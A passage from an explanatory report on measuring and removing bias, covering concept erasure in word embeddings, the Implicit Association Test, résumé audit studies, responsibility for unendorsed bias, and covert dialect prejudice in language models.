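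Gonen and Goldberg explain that the gender direction, *g*, is a good indicator of the bias but does not capture all of it. Subtracting it changes how close a word is to "he" and "she" but leaves most other distances nearly unchanged. In this report's terms, a word's lean towards "he" or "she" is close to a represented bias, since anyone who knows *g* can read it from a single vector, while the pattern among neighbours is encoded. Johnson's nearest-neighbour classifier depends entirely on such distances, so it would still tend to group "nurse" with "receptionist" if it used the corrected vectors. For the same reason, Gonen and Goldberg worry that résumé software could extend a penalty from a few stereotypically female words to others nearby, even if no word's vector leaned towards "she".

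Some of the 92.5 per cent must come from unobjectionable similarities between words. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, as Bolukbasi and colleagues note, but they would be neighbours even in a society without stereotypes. Still, the experiments refute the idea that a vector with no lean is neutral. The 2016 remedy set its own measure of bias to zero, so that measure could no longer detect whatever bias was left.

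### Removing every direction a linear classifier can use

If removing one direction is not enough, more can be removed. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) automated this in *Null It Out*. They trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results, to tell female-leaning words from male-leaning ones. They subtracted the direction it used, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated the process 35 times. In the three-number example, the second round would find and delete the second number. All four jobs would then have the same vector after rescaling, which would remove the stereotype along with every other difference between the jobs. Vectors with 300 numbers keep many more of the differences between words.

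Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. After ten directions defined by word pairs such as "she" and "he" were removed, a linear classifier still identified a word's gender lean 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent after ten learned directions were removed. After all 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, no better than guessing.

Other tests gave conflicting results on the same vectors. WEAT no longer showed a significant association between names and careers, mathematics or science, and a classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's did no better than chance. But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in a vector in more complicated ways, recovered the gender lean with 85 per cent accuracy. The correlation between a profession's gender lean and that of its neighbours had fallen only from 0.852 to 0.734. An auditor who ran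 only the first two tests would have concluded that the bias was gone.

Later methods removed gender information with less computation and more precision. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single well-chosen projection protected comparably well against linear classifiers and changed the other words less. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) also found one direction whose removal stopped linear classifiers from predicting gender, though non-linear ones still did so with over 90 per cent accuracy.

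*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves when this protection holds. Linear classifiers can learn nothing about group membership from a set of vectors if and only if every group has the same average vector. "Learn nothing" means that the best linear classifier does no better than one that gives every case the same answer, under any of a broad class of standard penalties for error. The paper also derives a formula for the smallest change to the vectors that makes the averages equal.

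Non-linear methods can sometimes recover gender even when both groups have the same average. Suppose one number in the vector is 2 or −2 for female-leaning words and 1 or −1 for male-leaning words, with each sign equally often. Both groups average zero, so the theorem applies. But a program that squares the number gets 4 for every female-leaning word and 1 for every male-leaning one, and can separate them perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can protect vectors against every non-linear method without damaging them, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the information could be hidden as it is in an encrypted message.

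Even linear classifiers can stay biased after a successful erasure. Belrose and colleagues tested their erasure method on a classifier that predicted people's professions from a large set of online biographies, represented as vectors from BERT, an early language model. They measured bias as the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in a given profession. Erasing gender lowered the overall gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent, but the gap grew to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction.

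The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to all the biographies taken together. Ravfogel and colleagues had already pointed out that gender can be detectable among the nurses in a dataset even when it is undetectable in the dataset as a whole.

### Erasing a concept that is tied to others

Recent research has tried to close both gaps, for non-linear methods and within subgroups. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, described non-linear erasure as largely an open problem and warned that non-linear edits may destroy unrelated information. Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, built a method that resists non-linear classifiers and tracked how much usefulness it gives up as it erases more. The trade-off was better for more capable language models, whose representations keep different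 concepts more separate.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which no classifier of any kind could recover the erased concept. Their program compresses each vector into an erased version, then tries to rebuild the original from that version plus the person's gender. If it rebuilds the original perfectly and the erased version is statistically independent of gender, the erased version keeps everything except the information about gender. Their method did better on the biographies than Akbari and colleagues' did. But training may not reach these conditions, and the theorem assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping. Gender and profession are not independent, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible in such cases.

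In a related result, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that whenever an attribute is associated with the task, linear erasure cannot remove the attribute both overall and within each task group unless it also removes the linear signal for the task. Suppose the attribute is sex, the task is identifying profession, and a vector contains a score that is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. If 80 per cent of the women in the data and 20 per cent of the men are nurses, the average score is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. An eraser that must equalise these averages can delete the score, which also deletes the information about profession, or add 0.6 to every man's score, which raises the men's average to 0.8. But then female nurses score 1 and male nurses 1.6, so anyone looking only at nurses can tell the sexes apart.

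They found the same pattern in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After LEACE, an attacker using only the erased data did worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. A standard audit would therefore have found no excess leakage, although the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The alternative from He and colleagues equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the performance lost with LEACE without leaking much more, but by design it leaves whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube.

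Their paper also warns about a common check, which is to train a linear classifier on the erased vectors and confirm that it does no better than chance. If the auditor uses the same data the engineers used to fit LEACE, the classifier is guaranteed to fail, even if it would succeed with new data.

### Bias scores and biased decisions

Scores such as WEAT are a poor guide to whether software that uses word vectors treats people differently. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared WEAT with the bias of finished applications across several tasks and languages. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases found no correlation or a negative one.

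Part of the mismatch arose because WEAT and the tests of the applications used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, but low or absent for programs that detect hate speech. Even for pronouns, a WEAT score of zero could occur alongside a difference of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

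The choice of data also affects how well internal measures predict bias in use. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in use when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. Calculated on a different dataset, the internal measure accounted for only 2.5 per cent of the variation in bias in use. The problem extends beyond early embeddings. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews later work on language models and notes that internal measures can disagree with one another and that a model's score can change while its behaviour stays the same.

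An internal test can show that information about gender is available to a program, but not that the program uses it. A low score may mean only that the test missed the information. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise developers to build test cases for each application and measure bias in its results. For résumé software, this means testing the outcomes before and after any correction to the vectors. The researchers would keep WEAT for studying bias in human writing.

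## Human evaluators who do not know their own bias

Psychologists disagree about whether the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures a person's associations, shows how that person treats other people. Their dispute is much like the one over word vectors, and Caliskan and colleagues adapted the IAT to make WEAT. Economists have mostly avoided the dispute by sending employers fictitious job applications and counting the replies.

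Researchers developed both methods because people give reassuring answers when asked about their prejudices. Galvan and Payne (2024), in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, report that more than 90 per cent of white and Black Americans support racially integrated schools, yet racial discrimination in hiring has stayed roughly constant since the late 1980s. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, explain why such answers may mislead. People may hide their views from others or themselves, and even someone with nothing to hide has limited access to the mental processes behind a judgment.

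### How the Implicit Association Test works

The IAT measures how quickly people sort words and pictures using two keys. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, describe a standard procedure with seven blocks of trials. In a version about race, the blocks could be:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
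| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | White faces and pleasant words | Black faces and unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | As in block 3 | As in block 3 |
| 5 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces and pleasant words | White faces and unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | As in block 6 | As in block 6 |

Faces and words alternate in blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7. Someone who associates pleasant things more strongly with white people than with Black people should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7. Half the participants do the two pairings in the opposite order, because practice at one pairing can slow people down at the other.

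To calculate the score, *D*, researchers drop responses that took more than ten seconds. They also exclude anyone who answered over a tenth of the trials in less than 300 milliseconds, which is too fast for a serious attempt. They replace the time for each wrong answer with the block's average for correct answers plus 600 milliseconds. If *M*₃ is the resulting average time in block 3, and *S*₃₆ is the standard deviation of the times in blocks 3 and 6 together, then

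*D* = ½ × [(*M*₆ − *M*₃) / *S*₃₆ + (*M*₇ − *M*₄) / *S*₄₇].

Suppose someone averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 950 in block 6, then 700 in block 4 and 820 in block 7, and the standard deviation for each pair of blocks is 300. The score is ½ × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.45. Dividing by the person's own standard deviation keeps slow responders from getting extreme scores just because all their times are longer.

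Scores range from −2 to 2, and Morehouse and Banaji treat scores within 0.15 of zero as little or no bias. Of 3.3 million Americans who took the race test online between 2007 and 2020, 65 per cent had a pro-white score, but only 29 per cent said they preferred white people. These people chose to visit the website, so they are not a representative sample. In *The Implicit Association Test*, Ratliff and Smith (2024) report pro-white scores for 73 per cent of white visitors and 41 per cent of Black visitors.

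Such percentages are correct only if a score of zero means no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point is about half a standard deviation above zero. If they are right, the test overstates the proportion of people with a pro-white bias by about 30 per cent. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, defend zero as the neutral point with an analysis of 36 studies whose results fit a theory that requires zero to be neutral.

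### What one person's score can show

When the same person takes the test twice, the two scores have an average correlation of only 0.50, according to a review of 58 studies that Greenwald and colleagues cite. If scores follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the people who score above average the first time will do so again, compared with half if the scores were pure chance. Greenwald and colleagues accept that one score is not enough to diagnose an individual. They recommend repeating the test, as doctors do with blood pressure. If one test has reliability *r*, the average of *k* tests has reliability

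*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For eight tests this gives 0.89, the same figure that Greenwald and colleagues report for the average of eight tests over two years.

The scores are also only weakly related to what people do. Galvan and Payne put the correlation between individuals' implicit bias and their discriminatory behaviour at 0.14 to 0.24, so the scores account for 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in behaviour. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* found an average correlation of 0.079 between the IAT and 250 outcome measures, so IAT scores account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in those outcomes.

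Some of that small contribution might come from attitudes that people would have reported anyway. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, finds no evidence that IATs improve predictions by a practically significant amount once researchers have people's own reports. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* found a small improvement. With self-reports held constant, people whose IAT score was one standard deviation higher differed by 0.12 standard deviations on the outcome. Whichever finding is right, an employer could not use the test to identify the recruiters who discriminate.

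### Bias on a test and bias that a person does not notice

People can often predict their own scores on the test, although its name suggests that they do not know about the biases it measures. In experiments by Hahn and colleagues (2014), participants predicted their results for several social groups and then took the tests. The median correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.65. Participants predicted their own scores better than those of people in general, so they were not just repeating common knowledge about prejudice. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* reports similar accuracy for gender stereotypes.

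People may still be surprised by their results because they use milder words for them than researchers do. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, had people predict their scores for foods as well as social groups. Participants tended to describe the same scores as "moderate" or "strong" for foods but "mild" for social groups.

In *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick conclude that psychologists have been studying the wrong thing. They define implicit bias as an effect of social cues, such as skin colour or a name, on the behaviour of someone who is unaware of that effect. To show that a recruiter has an implicit bias, a researcher must establish that applicants' race affects the recruiter's decisions and that the recruiter does not know it. An Implicit Association Test establishes neither, because it shows an effect on how fast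 the recruiter presses keys, and most people notice during the test that one pairing is harder.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues found that scores on the test predicted behaviour equally well whether or not people were likely to be aware of the bias. Gawronski and colleagues cite this finding against the argument that the scores might still predict unconscious discrimination elsewhere. At most, a score is a weak sign of biased behaviour in general.

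In *Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures*, Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick report that nine of the 11 published commentaries accepted the conclusion. Krajbich, one of the dissenters, objected that asking people to predict their scores may make them aware of a bias they had not noticed. That is a fair objection to the claim that people know their biases all along. It does not make the IAT a measure of unconscious bias, since people who can become aware of a bias simply by thinking about it hardly lack access to it.

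The evidence for this argument has a large gap. Studies have found, for example, that some people sit further away from a Black person than from a white one, but the experimenters seldom asked whether participants knew that race had affected where they sat. Even if asked, participants might lie. Gawronski and colleagues suggest studying people who strongly want to avoid bias and are able to correct for it. If race still affects their decisions, they probably have not noticed. That result still would not show whether the cause was a hidden belief or a comparison with remembered people, as in Johnson's example of the colleague who helps Jan.

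### People or places

Galvan and Payne interpret the same unstable scores differently. If a class takes the test at the beginning and end of a term, the students' ranking changes but the class average barely does. They explain this with Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg's "bias of crowds" model, in which a score mostly reflects the associations that a person's surroundings bring to mind. Those surroundings change less than individual scores do. Someone who lives in a segregated city sees every day which group has the better houses and jobs, and learns the association without being taught it.

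Several comparisons between places support the model. White residents of counties and states that relied more on slavery before abolition have higher pro-white scores today. In an analysis of 31 million births, the gap in rates of low birth weight between Black and white babies was 14 per cent larger in counties with high implicit bias.

But averages over many people would be stable even if each person had a fixed attitude and the test measured it badly, because the errors would largely cancel out. Connor and Evers (2020) prefer this explanation. Greenwald and colleagues' data give it some support, since scores correlate about as well over the longest intervals as over two days. Each score therefore seems to contain something lasting, which could come from the person or from where they live. In *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses*, Elder,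 Wilson and Calanchini (2023) used data on 2,036 people who took the race test twice to separate their associations from their ability to answer correctly. Only the ability was fairly stable. They could not tell whether the associations had changed or the test had measured them poorly.

The comparisons between counties also do not show what causes what. Poverty and segregation could produce both the associations and the poor health. Galvan and Payne think inequality creates implicit bias, which then helps maintain inequality.

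### What fictitious applicants reveal

Field experiments with fictitious applications are large-scale paired tests that do not depend on anyone's honesty or self-knowledge. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively white names 50 per cent more often than applicants with distinctively Black names.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the method to compare companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 Fortune 500 companies, with each company's jobs in different counties. They aimed to send four pairs of applications for each job, with a distinctively white name on one application in each pair and a distinctively Black name on the other. A computer randomly assigned education, work history and other details so that they would balance out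 across the more than 83,000 applications.

Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black names, at roughly 23 per cent compared with 25. This gap varied widely between companies, and the 20 per cent of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An experiment that pooled all the employers would have found no sex bias.

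In *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), the same economists graded 97 of the companies on how they treated Black applicants. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22 per cent more often than Black ones, while the 11 with the best grade showed very little bias.

Simple arithmetic explains why the method works better on a company than on a person. If employers contact 24 per cent of applicants and each racial group sends *n* applications, the standard error of the measured gap, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about

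√(2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / *n*).

| What the experiment tests | Applications | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One job | 8 | 30 percentage points |
| One company | 1,000 | 2.7 percentage points |
| All 108 companies | 83,000 | 0.3 percentage points |

The overall gap of 2.1 points is seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At a single company, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so Kline and colleagues used the results from all the other companies to help interpret each company's result. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected at most about one of these to be a mistake.

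A single job provides much less evidence, as Kline and Walters (2019) show in *Audits as Evidence*. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two white applicants. There are six ways to choose two applicants from four, so an employer who ignored race would choose these two one time in six. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56 per cent of the employers who called back exactly two applicants ignored race. Of all the employers who called back two, 34 per cent chose both white applicants. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an employer who did so was ignoring race is at most

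(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 = 0.27.

That is a good reason to investigate but too uncertain to justify an accusation. Kline and Walters estimate that a regulator who sent ten applications to each job could identify 7 to 10 per cent of discriminating jobs while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2 per cent of the others. Sending many more to one manager would probably arouse suspicion. The 2022 experiment spread its applications over different counties partly so that one manager would rarely handle several of the jobs. A gap at a company is therefore evidence of a pattern across its hiring but does not identify the managers responsible.

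The method also detects only the effects of the cue that the researchers change. If a manager rejects everyone with a career break, more women than men may be rejected, but changing the name on a résumé will not reveal this. The experiment also cannot show whether a manager is aware of their bias. A manager who deliberately discards applications from Black candidates produces the same gap as one who just thinks those candidates seem less suitable.

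### Who is responsible for a bias nobody endorses

The two managers' decisions are equally easy to judge under American law. Kline and colleagues explain that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has at least nominally broken the Civil Rights Act, whatever the motive. It is harder to judge whether the second manager deserves blame. Hellman's example of Jack, who turns Jamal down without realising that race influenced him, raises the same question.

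The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued in 2013 that people should not be blamed for a bias if they are completely unaware of it and have it only because they live in a sexist culture. But once they learn that they are probably biased, they can be blamed for doing nothing about it. Jules Holroyd had argued in 2012 against any general excuse, because people can learn about their biases without introspection and influence them indirectly even if they cannot switch them off. Natalia Washington and Daniel Kelly (2016) add that responsibility depends on what someone in a given role could have been expected to find out. A recruiter today, with decades of published research available, has less excuse than one with the same mental habits had in 1980.

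Neil Levy thinks people can still be excused even when they know about their bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015), he regards implicit attitudes as "patchy endorsements", which respond to some reasons and not to others. He argues that such attitudes are too poorly integrated with the rest of a person's mind to express what the person values. Robin Zheng (2016) separates the question of whether a bias reflects someone's character from the question of who should bear the burdens it creates. Jack's choice may not show that he is a racist, but he may still owe Jamal a remedy and have a duty to change how he hires.

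The research on predicting IAT scores weakens the excuse of ignorance but does not remove it. Jack may know that he feels less at ease with Black applicants without knowing that the feeling affected his view of Jamal's qualifications. If his bias is encoded, Levy's argument becomes stronger, because Jack has no belief that he could have endorsed. But Holroyd's reply still applies, since Jack, like Johnson's chess player, could look for a pattern in his past decisions. His employer can do this better because it has every recruiter's decisions, and it can also change the procedure for all of them. That seems a good reason to place most of the responsibility on the employer.

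### Changing minds

In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of attempts to change scores on implicit measures, with 87,418 participants. Many attempts succeeded, but most effects were smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, and most studies measured them within a single session. Forscher and colleagues found no evidence that changing the scores changed behaviour. Gawronski and colleagues suggest this may be because the studies mixed conscious and unconscious biases, and the scores might matter for only one of them. A simpler explanation is that the IAT does not measure a cause of the behaviour.

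The changes also fade quickly. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine methods on 6,321 people. All nine reduced the pro-white preference immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later.

*Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes* (2019), a systematic review, found that exposure to counter-stereotypical examples was among the more promising ways to reduce implicit bias, but that there was too little good evidence to recommend any method as reliable. Galvan and Payne describe an experiment in which participants saw Middle Eastern faces paired with positive images and then showed less bias than a control group. A meta-analysis of more than 200 studies found that effects of this kind are real but small. We should expect small effects if people judge by comparison with remembered cases. Johnson's classifier had only twelve records,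 so three new ones were enough to change the label it gave to a 70-year-old. A few new examples should affect a recruiter less, because recruiters have a lifetime of examples and will soon see more of the usual ones.

Employers can overestimate what training achieves. Ratliff and Smith imagine a company that gives its human resources staff an Implicit Association Test (IAT), trains them, and finds lower scores on a second test. Greenwald and colleagues point out that people's first IAT score tends to be more extreme than later ones, so the scores would probably have fallen even without the training. To measure the training's effect, the company would need to compare these staff with an untrained group.

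Trials that follow people back to work have had mixed results, most of them disappointing. Calvin Lai and Jaclyn Lisnek (2023) studied a day-long course taken by 3,764 American police officers. A month later, the officers knew more about bias but used the recommended strategies less than they had intended. In an earlier, more encouraging trial at the University of Wisconsin, Patricia Devine and colleagues (2017) gave some science and medical departments a workshop on breaking the habit of gender bias. Over the next two years, the share of women among new hires rose by an estimated 18 percentage points in those departments and stayed level in the others. That result comes from one university, and the departments had agreed to take part.

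### Changing the procedure

If a recruiter's bias is hard to remove, an employer can try to stop it from affecting decisions by removing names from applications. This backfired in a French experiment by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015). Companies that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview candidates from minorities. The companies had volunteered, and many seem to have treated minority candidates favourably when they could identify them. Anonymity also kept recruiters from making allowances for things like a gap in employment that discrimination might explain. Removing names might have helped at companies that discriminate, but those companies had less reason to volunteer.

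Another method is to set the criteria in advance. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate had experience on the street and the other had more formal education. Participants tended to rate whichever strength the man had as more important. When they had to decide how important each strength was before learning about the candidates, the preference for the man disappeared. Many of them may not have known that they were adjusting their standards, and the method didn't require them to know.

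Fixed criteria prevent evaluators from weighing the same evidence differently for different people. They do not help when the criteria themselves put a group at a disadvantage no matter who applies them, as with the publication counts in Johnson's philosophy department. The program at St George's applied its criteria with perfect consistency and was still biased.

Large companies may get some of the same benefit from centralised hiring. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that called applicants from fewer phone numbers, which suggests that a central office made the decisions. WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs* reports that diversity training, a chief diversity officer and a diverse board were not associated with less discrimination. These are correlations, and companies with central offices may differ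 in other ways. A company could test the effect by centralising hiring in some regions before others and comparing the gaps.

### Auditing a program instead of a person

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that replacing some human judgments with algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. Experiments with fictitious résumés give strong statistical evidence that employers discriminate, but a rejected applicant usually has to show what happened in their own case. A manager can nearly always give a plausible reason for a rejection, and may believe it. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence despite statistical evidence of racial disparities, and insisted on proof of discrimination in the particular case.

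Kline and colleagues needed thousands of applications because no manager judges the same applicant twice under the same conditions. Most scoring programs, by contrast, give the same application the same score every time. If an auditor changes only the name and the score changes, the auditor knows from that one comparison that the name made the difference for that applicant.

Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the program that scores applicants from the process that produced it. People choose the training data, the features and the label, which is the outcome to predict, and each choice can leave a record. If a company chose a label that understates one group's abilities, an auditor can find it in the files and train another model with a different label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital program. An auditor can't run the same test on a manager, because nobody can replace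 the manager's memories and see how the decisions change.

These advantages depend on rules that many companies have no reason to adopt on their own. Kleinberg and colleagues would require companies to keep the training data and records of how they built the program, and to let auditors examine and run it. Few outside researchers have had the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

Access to the program is still not enough to find an encoded bias. An auditor who compared names would find nothing wrong with our lender's program, because it sorts people by district. The auditor would also need to know each applicant's group and have a good measure of what the program should have predicted. With this information, an audit of the program could be far more thorough than any audit of a manager.

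An audit of a scoring program would leave out what people do with the scores. If a recruiter chooses among the applicants that the program recommends, the auditor also has to study the recruiter's choices, with all the difficulties of studying a person.

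## Language models that pass direct tests of prejudice

Employers have begun to use language models, which are programs that generate text, to help with hiring. An auditor can run a language model thousands of times, like any scoring program, and can also question it about a social group, as a psychologist might question a person. Recent models' answers to direct questions about stereotypes mostly reject them. Indirect tests often still find stereotyped associations, as the Implicit Association Test does with people.

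### What training on human approval changes

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model will continue a racist passage in the same way. The developer then pays people to compare the model's answers, trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their preferences, and adjusts the language model to produce more of the answers people prefer. If a user asks whether women are bad at managing people, raters prefer an answer that rejects the idea, and after many such comparisons the model gives that answer.

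Training on human feedback corrects only the prejudice that raters can see. Suppose a user asks what job would suit the writer of a message, and the model suggests cook. That answer doesn't look prejudiced unless the rater knows that the model suggests professor when the same message is in another dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, point out that common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of two dialects equally. Developers filter out much openly racist text, but they have no comparable filter for subtler material, such as web posts that parody the way Black Americans speak.

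The reward model can add its own bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Mire and colleagues in which reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English. Such scores would steer a language model away from the dialect.

### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues ran a paired test in which the only cue was dialect. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated each into Standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation starts "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because speakers of different dialects often discuss different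 things, and found similar results.

The adjectives came from studies, dating from 1933 to 2012, in which Americans chose traits to describe ethnic groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives each model most strongly associated with the dialect. For GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". In four of the five model families, the adjectives for the dialect were more negative than any Americans had given for African Americans in the earlier studies, and the adjectives for the named group were more positive than any.

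Hofmann and colleagues found that single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "going to", were enough to produce the negative associations, and that texts with more of these features produced stronger ones. They also tested Appalachian English and texts containing random errors, and found that a general tendency to rate non-standard English poorly did not explain the results.

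The dialect also affected decisions in hypothetical cases. When told only that someone was accused of a crime and had written a particular tweet, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent if it was in Standard American English. When the person had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of Standard American English with jobs such as professor or economist. These results show that the associations extend beyond adjectives, but the figures can't be used to predict error rates in real use, because no court would decide a case on a tweet.

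Larger models understood the dialect better and were more prejudiced against its speakers, but less prejudiced when the prompt named African Americans. The researchers studied the effect of feedback training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor, GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3, without feedback training | GPT-3.5, with feedback training |
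|---|---|---|
| The name of the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. Feedback training therefore seems to have widened the gap by improving the answers about the named group, not by worsening the judgments of speakers. However, this compares only two models, which may have differed in ways other than feedback training.

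### Word pairs and small decisions

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The journal *PNAS* published the research in 2025. One of the models, GPT-4, had done well on direct tests. For example, when a question about two people did not contain enough information for an answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 per cent of the time.

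The indirect test gives the model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two names after each. If the names are Julia and Ben, and the words are about weddings and offices, then

bias = share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about offices − 1.

Random pairing gives an average score of 0, and fully stereotyped pairing gives 1. In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", for a score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to be more biased.

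In a second test, the model has to make a decision. For instance, it writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then chooses which of them should run a workshop on weddings and which should run one on management. The models made stereotyped choices more often than expected by chance, again on 19 of the 21 topics. GPT-4 tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's. The models refused to answer about a fifth of the time.

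Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4's word pairs predicted its decisions. Each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability would be about 73 per cent at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, and its word pairs were already in the text when it generated its decision. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect a tendency to stay consistent within a response.

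Word-association bias rose with model size but decision bias did not, so a company could not safely use word-association scores to choose the model that decides most fairly. GPT-4 was much less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it compared people. It said yes to female students studying science 91 per cent of the time and to female students studying the humanities every time. However, many real decisions, including most hiring, compare candidates.

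Later studies have found the same gap between direct and indirect tests. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but most paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word test to medical topics and also found more bias in larger models. DeepSeek-Chat had an average score of 0.47, compared with 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

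### "Black" as a colour and as a race

The most extreme word scores may partly reflect associations with colours. English speakers talk of black moods and associate black with mourning, so a model could pair "black" with "agony" without any reference to people.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 with a version that had gone through alignment, the further training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. When the prompt stated an association between Black people and something bad, such as weapons, the base model agreed 49.6 per cent of the time and the aligned model 8.1 per cent. But when the models had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the aligned model gave "black" the negative word 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the base model.

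The aligned model's figure was almost the same, at 93.6 per cent, when the prompt made clear that the words were colours. It fell to 38.5 per cent, a slight lean in the other direction, when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words.

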